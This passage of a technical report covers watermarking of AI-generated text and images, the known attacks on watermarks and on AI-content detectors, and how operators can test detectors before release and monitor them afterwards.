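For two equally likely words, *d* is 0.5 and the average g-value is 0.625. If the model gives one word a probability of 99%, *d* is about 0.02 and the average is 0.505, almost the same as the 0.5 of unmarked text. The detector averages the g-values over the whole passage, so highly predictable words add almost no evidence of a watermark.

Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector caught 39% of 200-token prose passages and 56% to 59% of 400-token ones. On code, its AUROC was 0.55 for one model and 0.57 for the other, close to chance. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical, character for character, with and without watermarking, so they contained no watermark for an attacker to remove.

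### Which systems mark text, and how

Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024. Anthropic uses a version of the same watermarking method for Claude worldwide. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that text from six older models may not reliably carry the watermark when a developer changes the default sampling settings.

OpenAI uses SynthID for images and audio but its own method, textGrain, for text. In October 2026, it announced that it would mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the European Union, and API customers anywhere can turn the mark on. OpenAI says textGrain prepares several adjusted sets of next-token probabilities. Each set favours different tokens, but together they average out to the model's original probabilities. The key selects a set, and the model then randomly draws the next token from it. This random draw keeps responses to the same prompt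 more varied but weakens the link between the key and the words.

*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's own test results. At a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones. Detection was substantially lower for mathematics. It fell to 17% for text in which a quarter of the words had been changed. In another OpenAI test, with prompts in all 24 official EU languages, detection ranged from 42.2% for Romanian to 69.0% for Spanish before the company strengthened the watermark in the weaker languages. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

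Other providers have their own schemes. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, from 2 December 2026, reports detection rates of 91% to 95% at a stricter false positive rate of 0.1%. Such figures are a poor basis for ranking the schemes, because each provider tested its own models on its own texts.

Two papers from October 2026 seem to conflict on the textGrain watermark. *TextSeal2* (2026) reports that, of the schemes it compares, textGrain detects the most watermarked text at a given level of response variety. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, prove that editing can erase textGrain's mark from text in which the mark of an older method, Gumbel-max, would still be detectable. In Gumbel-max, the key completely determines the next token.

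Their proof concerns very long texts. Suppose that in a text of *n* tokens a share *n*<sup>−*p*</sup> still carries the mark after editing, and that the model's top choice falls short of certainty by *n*<sup>−*q*</sup>. Detection is then possible in the long run when

textGrain: *p* + *q* < 1/2

Gumbel-max: 2*p* + *q* < 1

If the model has plenty of choice, *q* is zero and the two conditions are the same. The surviving share has to be larger than about 1/√*n*, which agrees with the green-list calculation. The conditions differ when the model has little choice. For example, if 16% of the tokens in a 10,000-token text keep the mark and the model's top word typically has a probability of 97.5%, then *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.4, and Gumbel-max meets its condition but textGrain doesn't. The conditions describe what happens as texts grow without limit, so they can't be used to predict the result for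 one document of this length. They do suggest that textGrain is weakest on edited factual text. The comparison in *TextSeal2* concerns variety across responses, so both papers can be right.

### What paraphrasing does

When a second model paraphrases or translates a text, it chooses nearly every word again without the original key, so the surviving share *s* approaches zero. If the second model has its own watermark, the new text carries that one instead. For example, a translation by Claude carries Claude's watermark, whoever wrote the original. Nemecek and colleagues point out that nobody has settled how to check a text that has passed through several providers' models.

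A July 2026 study tested three watermarks against the standards that American courts apply to scientific evidence: KGW (the original green-list scheme), Unigram and a public implementation of SynthID-Text. The researchers used 15 prompts per method and obtained 846 valid paraphrases that kept the meaning. Among texts that the detector had recognised beforehand, paraphrasing removed the mark from all of those with KGW or Unigram and from 98.3% of those with SynthID-Text.

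These removal rates are good evidence that paraphrasing defeats the configurations tested, but weaker evidence about a well-tuned watermark on long passages, because the detectors missed most of the marked text even before paraphrasing. They missed 70% of KGW texts, 83% of Unigram texts and 80% of SynthID-Text texts. The texts they did recognise may have been only just above the threshold, so a much lighter attack might also have worked. The public SynthID-Text detector can also return "uncertain", and did so for 80% of its own unaltered watermarked text. The SynthID-Text configuration also wrongly flagged 5.4% of paraphrased human texts.

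Besides paraphrasing the text, an attacker can exploit how the detector adds up its evidence. In *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Omidi, Dong and Wang prove that the average g-value becomes vulnerable as the number of tournament rounds grows. They also report an attack that completely breaks SynthID-Text without access to its internals. The weakness probably arises because the early rounds remove most of the variety among the candidates. Later rounds then often compare identical candidates, and their g-values add noise to the average but little signal.

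It is unclear how far this applies to Gemini or Claude, because neither Google nor Anthropic has disclosed its full configuration. The proof concerns the plain average, while the reference software also includes a detector trained to weigh the evidence.

### Unmarked text that looks marked

If editing makes marked text harder to detect, an operator could lower the detection threshold, but this raises the false positive rate (FPR), which may already be higher than the operator thinks. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, tested text and image watermarks with 1,000 keys and a nominal FPR of 1%. They found that the nominal rate often holds only as an average over all possible keys. Suppose the FPR is 0% for 90% of keys and 10% for the rest. The average is 1%, but a provider uses one key for everything, so its FPR is either 0% or 10%.

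The *z* formula for green-list watermarks treats each token of human text as an independent draw. But writers repeat common phrases, and if a key happens to make those phrases green, ordinary prose scores too high.

The operator of the practical SynthID-Text detector sets its threshold on a sample of unmarked text, which works only if later texts resemble the sample. On Python code, Dao and colleagues found that the false positive rate (FPR) exceeded the nominal rate with every key, and with some keys the detector flagged more than 40% of unmarked samples. For textGrain, which they rebuilt from OpenAI's technical report, the average FPR stayed near 1%, but the rate was well above that for some keys. The companies' real keys are secret, so these results don't reveal the FPR of any deployed detector, but they show that a provider has to measure the FPR for its own key and for each kind of text.

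Dao and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold where the theory supports one. The operator picks a tolerable FPR for the key in use and a tolerable chance of having drawn a bad key, then multiplies them to get the new threshold. If both are 0.5%, the detector flags a text only when unwatermarked text would have less than a 1 in 40,000 chance of scoring as high. In the green-list example, this raises the threshold on *z* from 2.33 to about 4.06. The detector would then miss about half of the 400-token passages even if they were unedited, and passages would have to be about 800 tokens long for it to catch 95% of them. Dao and colleagues report only a small loss of TPR for most schemes, presumably because their test texts carried a stronger signal than this example. The correction doesn't work for detectors that set their threshold on a sample, such as SynthID-Text's.

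### Image watermarks and their threat model

An image watermark has to change the pixels. SynthID-Image does this after the image has been generated. One neural network, the encoder, adds an imperceptible pattern, and another, the decoder, checks for it. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) report in *SynthID-Image* that Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way. The encoder works on images from any generator, so other companies can use it too.

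Other schemes mark the image as the model generates it. Stable Signature adjusts the last part of the image model so that every output contains the same string of bits. Tree-Ring places a pattern in the random noise that the model turns into a picture.

Watermarks that hide a string of bits are tested with statistics similar to those for a green list. With 100 bits, an unmarked image matches the provider's string in about 50 places by chance, with a standard deviation of 5. A marked image that matches in 90 places has a *z* of 8. If processing randomizes half the bits, about 70 still match and *z* drops to 4. The operator of a text detector can ask for a longer passage, but an image has a fixed size, and adding more bits or a stronger pattern makes the watermark easier to see.

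A threat model is a description of what attackers want, what they can access and what resources they have. Gowal and colleagues list four kinds of attack on SynthID-Image: evasion, forgery, model stealing and secret extraction. In model stealing, the attacker builds a working copy of part of the system. In secret extraction, the attacker recovers information that the operator meant to keep hidden. Model stealing makes the other attacks easier. An attacker with a copy of the decoder can test altered images in private as often as necessary, and one with a copy of the encoder could add the watermark to any photograph.

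The severity of each threat depends on what the operator makes available, so an encoder that only Google runs carries less risk than one that many customers can download. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aim to make the important attacks difficult and expensive. Their measures include limiting queries to the detector, restricting encoder access to trusted customers, and varying the watermarks enough to make them hard to imitate.

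### Regeneration and ordinary processing

Regenerating an image weakens its watermark in roughly the way paraphrasing weakens a watermark in text. A second model reduces the picture to a compact description, or partly covers it with noise, and then rebuilds it. The new picture shows the same scene, but the second model has filled in the fine detail based on what it learned from other images. A faint pattern unrelated to the scene is therefore unlikely to reappear. Watermarks that affect the larger composition should survive better, because the second model has to preserve the composition for the picture to remain useful.

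Researchers at the University of Waterloo attacked both kinds of watermark without regenerating the image. They reasoned that to be invisible and survive cropping and resizing, a watermark has to sit in the image's frequencies, meaning the way brightness varies across the picture. Their attack disturbs those frequencies and requires no knowledge of the watermarking scheme and no access to the detector. The university's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* reports that the attack worked more than half the time on different AI models, including on SynthID and Stable Signature.

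That result doesn't support the university's statement that the attack can remove any AI image watermark. A detector that still recognises a little under half of the attacked images is useful, particularly if the attacker can't check which ones it missed. However, an average TPR would hardly show the damage. If attackers alter 2% of all marked images and succeed half the time, the overall TPR falls by only one percentage point, but the additional missed images are all ones that someone deliberately disguised.

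Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026) assesses SynthID more favourably, though it says the watermark doesn't solve AI misinformation. The two assessments may concern different versions of SynthID, since the Waterloo attack appeared at a conference in 2025 and the article in July 2026.

According to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*, the SynthID watermark was still readable in a hoax image of the American senator Mitch McConnell after people had taken screenshots of it and shared it on several platforms. Meta uses a different watermark, Content Seal. The EBU, an alliance of public broadcasters, cites a Reuters analysis from July 2026 in which Meta's detector missed some of the company's own images after they were cropped. Cropping is common, so such misses could happen without an attacker.

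### How signed metadata disappears

Signed metadata is trivial to remove, as Gowal and colleagues note. Most files have none, and an ordinary upload can strip it, so its absence doesn't show that someone removed it deliberately.

The effect of removing signed metadata depends on whether the file also has a watermark. OpenAI's images have both signed metadata and a SynthID watermark, so a screenshot that drops the metadata may still carry the watermark. PDFs from OpenAI's tools have only metadata. Image files from Claude also have only metadata, because Anthropic attaches a signed record without changing the picture itself, so a screenshot of one carries no mark.

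Adding signed metadata to a watermark may improve detection only slightly. Suppose metadata survives on 10% of the images that reach a platform and the watermark survives on 80%. If the losses are independent, the two together identify 82% of the images, two percentage points more than the watermark alone. Metadata is still worth having because it can record which tool made the file and what happened to it later, whereas a watermark usually carries much less information. The watermark provides nearly all the protection against someone who wants to hide an image's origin.

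### Forgery

An attacker can forge a mark to make a company seem responsible for content its model never produced, or to help a politician dismiss a genuine recording as AI-generated. A mark that is hard to remove can still be easy to forge, so the European Commission (2026), in a study of ways to mark AI-generated text, assesses how hard a mark is to learn and forge separately from how well it resists editing.

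A watermark's resistance to editing can even help a forger. If an attacker changes three words in the 400-token passage with a *z* of 4 so that it states the opposite of what the model wrote, the changes spoil the check on about six tokens, and *z* falls only to 3.94. The detector still attributes the passage to the provider, whose model did write nearly all of it. With signed metadata, by contrast, changing a single pixel breaks the match between a file and its record, so an attacker can't alter signed content unnoticed, but anyone can delete the record.

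Other forgers try to learn the mark itself. A watermark repeatedly favours certain choices, and someone who collects enough marked text may be able to estimate which ones. A fixed green list is the easiest to learn. Lists that depend on several preceding words are harder, but editing the text removes more of their signal. *Constitution-Guided Watermarking* (2026) mentions research in which the provider chooses at random among several keys, which limits how often a forger can succeed. Nemecek and colleagues describe schemes whose public key lets anyone verify a mark but not create one.

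Someone can also put a genuine watermark on human work, without breaking the watermarking scheme, by having Claude heavily edit or translate a person's essay. A faithful copy would carry little or no watermark, because copying leaves the model no words to choose. OpenAI's signals don't show how much its tools contributed either, so a genuine photograph could acquire an AI mark through a small correction in an image tool. Calling that photograph "AI-generated" because of the mark would be wrong, even though the detector had worked correctly.

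Forging signed metadata from a known company should require its private key or a way to misuse its signing service. Without either, a forger can sign a false record with their own certificate. Software that implements the C2PA standard would then rate the record "valid" but not "trusted", and a platform that shows the same tick for both would mislead its users. A trusted signature doesn't rule out deception, since a camera that signs its pictures will also sign a photograph of a screen showing an AI-generated image.

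Checking a watermark against the metadata can expose some forgeries, for example when a photograph carries both an AI watermark and a trusted record from a camera. The check can't expose a forged watermark on a photograph with no such record, because the photograph looks the same as an AI-generated image that has lost its metadata. The photographer's best defence is the original file, with its signed record if the camera made one.

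## Testing before release and repeating the tests afterwards

An operator can find many of these weaknesses before release by running samples of known origin through the detector, altering them as an attacker or an ordinary user might, and counting the errors. The results hold for the samples, alterations and detector version tested. All three change after release, so the operator has to repeat the tests.

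### Decisions to make before the first test

A release test starts from a threat model, which determines the attacks to include. If students never see a school's detector, the school mainly needs to test against general-purpose rewriting. A platform where anyone can upload altered copies of an image until one passes also needs to test attacks that use many queries. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) built the test material for *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* from a threat model in which AI-run accounts impersonate real social media users. Their dataset pairs human messages with AI-generated ones, in several languages and from several platforms. They blame the frequent failures of existing detectors in real use mainly on a lack of samples whose origin is known.

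Testers should also fix the threshold before they look at any altered content. If they choose a new threshold for each attack, they can bring the false positive rate (FPR) back to 1% every time and will never see an attack raise it. In live use, nobody knows which texts are altered, so the same threshold has to apply to every text.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, use two rules for choosing a threshold. One maximises Youden's *J*, the difference between the two rates:

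*J* = TPR − FPR

The other sets a "policy cap" *c*, the highest FPR the operator will tolerate, and looks for the best detection within it:

maximise TPR(τ) subject to FPR(τ) ≤ *c*

The two rules can give very different results. Suppose a lenient threshold has a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 5%, while a strict one has 90% and 0.5%. *J* is 0.94 for the lenient threshold and 0.895 for the strict one, so the first rule selects the lenient threshold. An FPR cap of 0.5%, the strict level that Jabarian and Imas use, selects the strict one. Among 10,000 documents of which 1,000 are AI-generated, the lenient threshold catches 90 more AI documents than the strict one but wrongly flags 450 human documents instead of 45. Youden's *J* gives a percentage point of false accusations the same weight as a percentage point of missed AI text, which few schools would accept.

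Testers should also run the exact version users will get. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, tested a detector from their own company, BitMind, on 19 public datasets. They used one dated version without adjusting it for any dataset, and BitMind offered customers the same version so that others could check the results.

### Choosing the known samples

If testers split their samples at random, the same generators end up in both the training set and the test set, and the test doesn't measure how the detector handles a new one. Withholding some generators from training is better. AI-GenBench, an image benchmark described by Miyachi and Uys, imitates conditions after release by training detectors on generators from before a cutoff date and testing them on later ones. For eight of the nine text detectors that Shill and Nandi tested, the choice of generator affected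 AUROC more than any attack did. Binoculars had an AUROC 0.57 higher on its best generator than on its worst, while the most damaging attack lowered it by 0.18.

Testers should withhold some topics and human authors too. *LLM Detectors Still Fall Short of Real World* (2024) reports that a detector trained for the purpose could handle unfamiliar language models and unseen attacks but failed on new human-written texts. Training to resist evasion may have fitted the detector too closely to the human examples it had seen. A test with new attacks but familiar human writing would not have revealed this failure.

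The human and AI samples should also match in every respect except origin. Miyachi and Uys note that differences in compression and resolution distorted results on GenImage, a large image benchmark. If most of the real pictures in a test are more heavily compressed than the fakes, a detector can score well by recognising compression.

The labels in test sets also need checking. DetectRL, a public collection for testing text detectors, includes ready-made test sets. Shill and Nandi found that 336 of the 1,008 records labelled "human" in one of these sets contained machine text. A perfect detector would therefore appear to have a false positive rate of 33% on that set.

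An average over all samples can hide large errors for some people, so testers should report results by length, language and writer group. When Shill and Nandi cut texts to 50 words, the TPR of the classifier RADAR rose from 24% to 74%, but at the same threshold it also flagged 61% of the human texts. Fast-DetectGPT's FPR stayed at 1% on the short texts, but its TPR fell from 72% to 32%. Shill and Nandi also cite a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues in which detectors wrongly flagged more than 60% of essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers.

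Reporting the FPR by group requires many human-made items. If a detector flags none of *n* such items, the 95% upper limit on its FPR is about 3/*n*. Showing that the FPR for one group is below 1% therefore takes about 300 human-made items from that group with no false flags, and showing below 0.5% takes about 600.

### Altering human content as well

Because most robustness tests alter only the AI-generated items, Shill and Nandi ran a two-sided evaluation, which makes the same changes to the human-written ones. They took 1,440 human and 720 AI texts from each of two collections, DetectRL and RAID (unrelated to the image set of the same name). The changes included paraphrasing, synonyms, misspellings, extra spaces, look-alike letters and invisible characters. They tested nine detectors on eleven kinds of change for RAID and seven for DetectRL, which gave 162 combinations to compare.

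The changes appeared to improve AUROC in 39 of the 162 combinations when the human text was left untouched, and 31 of these gains were statistically significant. When the human text was given the same changes, no significant gain remained, and AUROC fell significantly in 93 combinations.

The apparent gains arise because a change can raise human scores as well as AI scores. Consider a scale on which unaltered human text averages 0 and unaltered AI text averages 1. In one of Shill and Nandi's examples, invisible characters raised human scores by 2.3 and AI scores by 1.4, moving the averages to 2.3 and 2.4. A one-sided test compares altered AI text at 2.4 with unaltered human text at 0, so detection appears to have improved. But altered human text averages 2.3, so the detector can hardly tell it from altered AI text.

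The detector that averages log probabilities shows the effect most clearly. Invisible characters raised its AUROC from 0.752 to 0.996 in the one-sided comparison but lowered it to 0.576 in the two-sided one. At a threshold meant to flag 1% of human texts, the detector flagged 98% of the altered human texts from RAID and all 1,440 from DetectRL.

That 100% is a worst case, because the invisible characters were so dense that the altered texts shared almost no three-character sequences with the originals. Text copied from a web page might contain only a handful of them. Removing the characters before scoring brought this detector's false positives on RAID back to 1%. A test report should state whether the detector cleans its input, because results for this kind of attack depend mostly on that.

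Ordinary writers are more likely to paraphrase or translate their text, and these changes caused fewer but still serious errors. Binoculars flagged 14% of the paraphrased human texts from RAID. Shill and Nandi tested RADAR on DetectRL texts that software had translated into another language and back. It flagged 37% of the human texts, although its one-sided AUROC had risen from 0.921 to 0.956. An operator who permits machine translation would have to count those flags as errors. On RAID, every detector had an FPR of 2% or less for human texts with misspellings, alternative spellings, extra spaces or missing articles.

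Some attacks hide AI text without causing detectors to flag much human text. Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms cut the Binoculars detector's true positive rate on the RAID benchmark from 74% to 30%, and the detector flagged almost none of the human texts altered in the same way. Altering only the AI texts is enough to assess this attack, but testers can't know that without altering the human texts too.

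Shill and Nandi's results for paraphrased AI text are less consistent than their summary suggests. On RAID, a single pass through a standard paraphrasing model raised one-sided AUROC for five of the nine detectors but lowered TPR at 1% FPR for all nine. On DetectRL, their tables show TPR rising for five of the nine, so an operator can't assume that a paraphrasing result from one collection will hold for another. The study covers only English text from 2024 and includes no attacks adapted to a particular detector, so it would not be a complete release test.

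### Why another study found detectors reliable

Jabarian and Imas reported much more favourable results in August 2025. They tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero) and an open classifier built on the language model RoBERTa. Their 1,992 passages covered news, blogs, consumer reviews, novels, restaurant reviews and résumés, and the AI-generated ones came from four leading models of the time. On medium and long passages, Pangram made almost no errors in either direction. It also continued to catch AI passages after a commercial "humanizer" had rewritten them to look human. OriginalityAI and GPTZero were more susceptible to the humanizer. Only Pangram detected AI text accurately while meeting the 0.5% cap on false positives.

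The two studies conflict less than they seem to, mainly because they tested different detectors. Shill and Nandi tested nine, all freely available research detectors. The one open detector that Jabarian and Imas tested also did badly, and they call it unsuitable for high-stakes use. Pangram performed well and Binoculars poorly, but an operator can infer little about either detector from the other's results.

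The studies also used different generators. Jabarian and Imas used recent commercial models, while the detectors in Shill and Nandi's study did worst on text from older models without chat training, which few people now use to write essays or reviews. In this respect, Jabarian and Imas's 2025 study is closer to what a school would face.

Its evidence on attacks is narrower. The humanizer result covers only altered AI passages, so it doesn't show how often Pangram would flag human writing that similar software had rewritten. The humanizer was also a general product, and an attack adapted to Pangram could be more effective.

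The near-zero error rates are also too imprecise for strict caps. Even if all 1,992 passages were human, each of the six genres would have 332 on average, and zero false flags among 332 would still be consistent with an FPR of up to 0.9%. The study is good evidence that the best commercial detectors work well on ordinary, unaltered AI prose, but it is too small to confirm that any genre stays below the 0.5% cap.

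### Attacking each new version

A static test uses a fixed set of attacks, so it is useful for comparing versions of a detector. But developers can also train on those attacks. If they do, a good score shows only that the detector handles attacks they already knew about. In an iterated test, attackers try to fool the current version, developers retrain it on the attacks that succeed, and the attackers then try to fool the retrained version.

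*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019) set out such a procedure for software that detects offensive messages. Crowdworkers wrote messages that they considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. The researchers trained a new classifier on these messages and then asked the workers to fool it, for three rounds in all. From the second round on, a message counted only if it fooled both the original classifier and the newest one. This rule excludes messages that the original classifier caught but the new one misses, so testers who follow it need to check separately for abilities lost in retraining.

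Ren and colleagues applied the same idea to AI-text detectors, using a coding agent instead of crowdworkers. In each round, the agent looked for a way to rewrite AI-generated abstracts so that the current detector usually classified them as human-written. The researchers confirmed that the method worked on texts the agent had not used, produced 10,000 abstracts in the new style, and trained the next detector on all the ordinary and adversarial text collected so far.

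BitMind's detector comes from a larger and more continuous version of this process. Miyachi and Uys describe an open competition with financial rewards, in which some participants generate media to fool current detectors and others submit detectors to catch it. The organisers refresh the test material about every four hours. The company then develops the winning designs into dated versions of its product, and each version stays fixed until the next is released.

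Suppose a detector catches 95% of ordinary AI text and an attack cuts this to 30%. After retraining, the detector catches 90% of the text altered by that attack, but a second attack, aimed at the retrained detector, cuts detection to 40%. Testing the retrained detector only on text from the first attack would miss this drop. Testers should also record how many queries and how much time each attack took. If the first attack took an hour and the second a month, retraining made evasion harder, even though both attacks succeeded.

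### Benchmarks and the content people share

Even a careful release test uses samples that the testers chose, and these may differ from what users later submit. Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, using images, audio and video that people had flagged as possibly AI-manipulated during 2024. The material came from social media and a free checking service popular with journalists. It included 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages.

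Chandra and colleagues tested nine open detectors, three for each medium. The detectors' AUROCs ranged from 0.87 to 1.00 on their original test data, but on the new material the highest AUROC was 0.63 and most were close to chance. They reported an average fall in AUROC of 48% for audio, 45% for images and 50% for video, although the video figures in their results table give a fall of about 41%. The best commercial detectors had accuracies of 78% for video, 82% for images and 89% for audio. The 89% for audio may be too high, because in doubtful cases the labellers marked a recording as fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed.

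People often submitted items because they could not judge them by eye, so these items are probably harder to classify than the average post. They may still be a fair sample of what people check with a detector.

Outdated training data explained part of the failure. Two of the open video detectors were 21% less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models, a newer type of generator, than on other videos. After the researchers retrained them on part of the new collection, the gap shrank to 5%. Retraining helped less with other problems. Retrained audio detectors were still 18% less accurate on clips with background music. Because music is common in shared video, a release test should include it among the ordinary changes made to clips.

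Newer detectors have done somewhat better on the same material. Miyachi and Uys report an AUROC of 0.822 on the videos and 0.915 on the images for BitMind's April 2026 version, compared with 0.79 and 0.90 for the best commercial detectors of December 2024. At 1% FPR, however, BitMind's detector caught only 24% of the fake videos. The collection was about two years old by then, and developers had had time to train on output from the generators used to make the fakes. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the detector works on fakes made in 2026.

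Miyachi and Uys compared successive versions of their detector on media from generators that were not represented in the oldest version's training data. AUROC rose from 0.842 to 0.902 for images and from 0.864 to 0.936 for video. Later versions may have been trained on media from some of those generators, so the gains are better evidence that frequent updates help than that the detector can recognise media from unfamiliar generators.

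### What to repeat after release

Each part of the release test has a corresponding test after release. Rerunning the original test unchanged would only confirm that the software still works as before.

| Before release | After release |
|---|---|
| Write a threat model | Revise it when attackers gain new tools, cheaper access or new reasons to attack |
| Withhold some generators and subjects from training | Test each new generator before adding its output to the training data |
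| Apply ordinary processing to human and AI items | Add the editing tools, file formats and compression that users have since adopted |
| Have testers attack the finished detector | Attack every updated version afresh, and rerun all earlier attacks |
| Fix the threshold on separate human samples | Measure the FPR at the live threshold on recent human samples |
| Report errors by length, language and writer group | Add each new group, and look for groups whose error rates have changed |

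Recent human-made samples are the hardest to get. Text from before 2022 is almost certainly human, but human writing has changed since then, and a tester can't assume that a new document from the internet was written by a person. Reliable sources include writing done under supervision and photographs whose original camera files the tester holds.

### When to retest

Some events call for an immediate retest, and the operator can use the type of event to decide what to test first. A new generator, for example, changes the AI-generated content but not the human content, so the operator can begin with AI samples alone. About 200 samples are enough to reveal a serious failure. If the measured TPR is 70%, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so the operator can conclude that the detector no longer catches 95% of AI-generated content.

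Testers should try a new attack on both AI-generated and human-made samples, because it may also raise the scores of the human ones. They should first reproduce the attack as originally described and then adapt it to their own detector, since an attack that fails at first may need only a small adjustment to succeed.

After an update to the detector, the operator should repeat the entire test, even if the new version is more accurate on ordinary samples. Shill and Nandi gave Fast-DetectGPT a larger pair of language models, which raised its AUROC on unaltered RAID texts from 0.828 to 0.854. However, the share of human texts containing invisible characters that it flagged as AI-generated rose from 2% to 99.9%. An operator who rents a detector may not learn of such a change unless the contract requires the vendor to announce updates.

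When a new user group arrives, such as students who write in a second language, the human-written test samples matter most because they are used to measure the detector's false positive rate for that group. The operator should measure this rate before anyone acts on a flag against a member of the group.

Changing the interface can change error rates even if the detector stays the same. If a website lowers its minimum length to 50 words, a detector like RADAR would start flagging most short human texts. A new upload page may compress images more heavily, and one that shows a score instead of a verdict gives attackers more information.

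Gradual changes in how people write text or edit photographs come with no such event. To catch them, the operator needs to retest on a fixed schedule and monitor signals from live use.

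## Monitoring a detector in use

Live content arrives without labels. The operator can count the items a detector flags, but the AI-generated items that evade it look like human work and end up in the same pile. Many operators would like to know how much AI content they receive, and they can estimate it from the flag rate *f*, the share of all items that the detector flags. With π for the AI share,

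*f* = π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR, so π = (*f* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It works only while the two error rates are up to date.

Suppose that 30% of the content is AI-generated and the detector has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. It flags 27.7% of all items, and correcting for these rates gives the true share, 30%. Evasion then cuts the TPR to 60%, and the flag rate falls to 18.7%. An operator who still uses the old rates calculates (18.7 − 1) / (90 − 1), or about 20%, and concludes that AI use has dropped by a third, although the true share is still 30%.

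| | True AI share | TPR | Flag rate | AI share estimated with the old rates | AI share of unflagged items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 30% | 90% | 27.7% | 30% | 4.1% |
| Evasion | 30% | 60% | 18.7% | 19.9% | 14.8% |
| Real fall in AI use | 19.9% | 90% | 18.7% | 19.9% | 2.4% |
| Evasion while AI use grows | 45.3% | 60% | 27.7% | 30% | 25.0% |

The last row is the most worrying. The effects of evasion and growth in AI use cancel out, so the flag rate does not change even though a quarter of the unflagged items are AI-generated. The operator needs a new estimate of the TPR, or at least some sign that the old one no longer holds.

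### Known samples on a schedule

The most direct check is to run samples of known origin through the live detector at regular intervals. The samples should go through the same upload page or programming interface as users' content, so that the test also covers resizing, text cleaning and the display of results.

The number of samples depends on the size of the fall the operator wants to notice. Let *p*<sub>0</sub> be the normal TPR and *p*<sub>1</sub> the reduced one. The approximate number of AI items is

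*n* = [(*z*<sub>α</sub>√(*p*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)) + *z*<sub>β</sub>√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>))) / (*p*<sub>0</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)]²

Here *z*<sub>α</sub> is 1.645 if the operator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, and *z*<sub>β</sub> is 1.282 for a 90% chance of noticing a real fall. For a fall from 95% to 85%, *n* is about 67, and the operator investigates if the detector misses seven or more of the 67. Detecting smaller falls requires far more samples, about 220 for a fall to 90% and nearly 1,200 for a fall to 93%.

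Checking the FPR takes more work because a tolerable FPR is so small. If the detector flags none of 3,000 human-made items, the operator can say with 95% confidence that the FPR is below 0.1%. If it flags one, the operator needs about 4,750 items to say the same. Even a detector with a true FPR of 0.02% has only a 55% chance of flagging none of 3,000 items, so an operator who needs this assurance should plan for the larger number.

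The uncertainty is much greater with a few hundred items. A public version of SynthID-Text falsely flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts, an FPR of 5.4%, and *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 3.0% to 9.7%. The interval rules out an FPR of 1% for this kind of text, but an operator could not tell from it whether a later result of 8% meant the detector had got worse.

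These calculations treat the samples as independent, but sixty-seven essays from one prompt and one model are closer to a single observation repeated many times. For watermarks, the samples also have to cover the different products that apply the mark, because a failure on one model or platform would not appear in samples from another. In December 2026, Anthropic listed 19 Claude models that watermark text and offered them through its own products and three cloud platforms.

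Operators need both old and new samples. Rerunning old samples reveals changes in the detector's software, while new generators and new kinds of evasion show up only in new samples.

Even new samples contain only the alterations that the tester thought to include. If a third of the people submitting AI text start using a rewriting method that always evades the detector, the live TPR falls from 90% to 60%, but the tester's own samples, made without that method, still give 90%. A steady result on known samples therefore shows that the detector still works on familiar content, but not that nobody is evading it.

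### An alarm that adds up the evidence

An operator who runs the 67-item test every week has a 5% risk of a false alarm each time and a 93% chance of at least one over a year. Waiting for alarms two weeks in a row before acting would reduce false alarms but delay the response to a real attack.

A sequential alarm handles this better by carrying evidence forward from one sample to the next. The best-known version is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". It keeps a running tally that starts at zero and can't go below it:

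*C*<sub>t</sub> = max(0, *C*<sub>t−1</sub> + *w*<sub>t</sub>)

Each known AI item changes the tally by a weight *w*<sub>t</sub>. To watch for a fall in TPR from 95% to 85%, the operator can add 10 points for every miss and subtract 1 for every catch. These weights reflect how much more or less likely each result is at the lower TPR. A miss is three times as likely at 85% as at 95%, while a catch is only slightly less likely. Taking logarithms of these ratios allows the evidence to be added, and a miss then counts about ten times as much as a catch.

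If the alarm threshold is 40 points, four misses in a row will trigger it, and so will five misses within 15 items. Occasional misses won't, because the catches between them bring the tally back down. While the TPR stays at 95%, this alarm goes off by mistake about once every 2,100 items on average. If the TPR falls to 85%, the alarm takes an average of about 54 items to go off, starting from a tally of zero. Separate batches of 67 are worse on both measures, giving a false alarm about every 1,350 items and taking an average of about 75 items to detect the fall. At ten known items a day, the CUSUM alarm would give a false alarm about every seven months and would usually detect the fall within a week or so.

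The weights determine which changes the tally can detect. With these weights, the tally tends to rise only if the detector misses more than one item in eleven. A slow decline to a TPR of 92% could therefore continue for a long time without an alarm, so an operator who cares about such a decline needs a second tally with different weights.

### Random audits of live content

An audit covers content that known samples leave out, because the operator draws items at random from what people actually submit. Someone then investigates where each item came from, for instance by asking for earlier drafts, the original camera file or an interview with the author.

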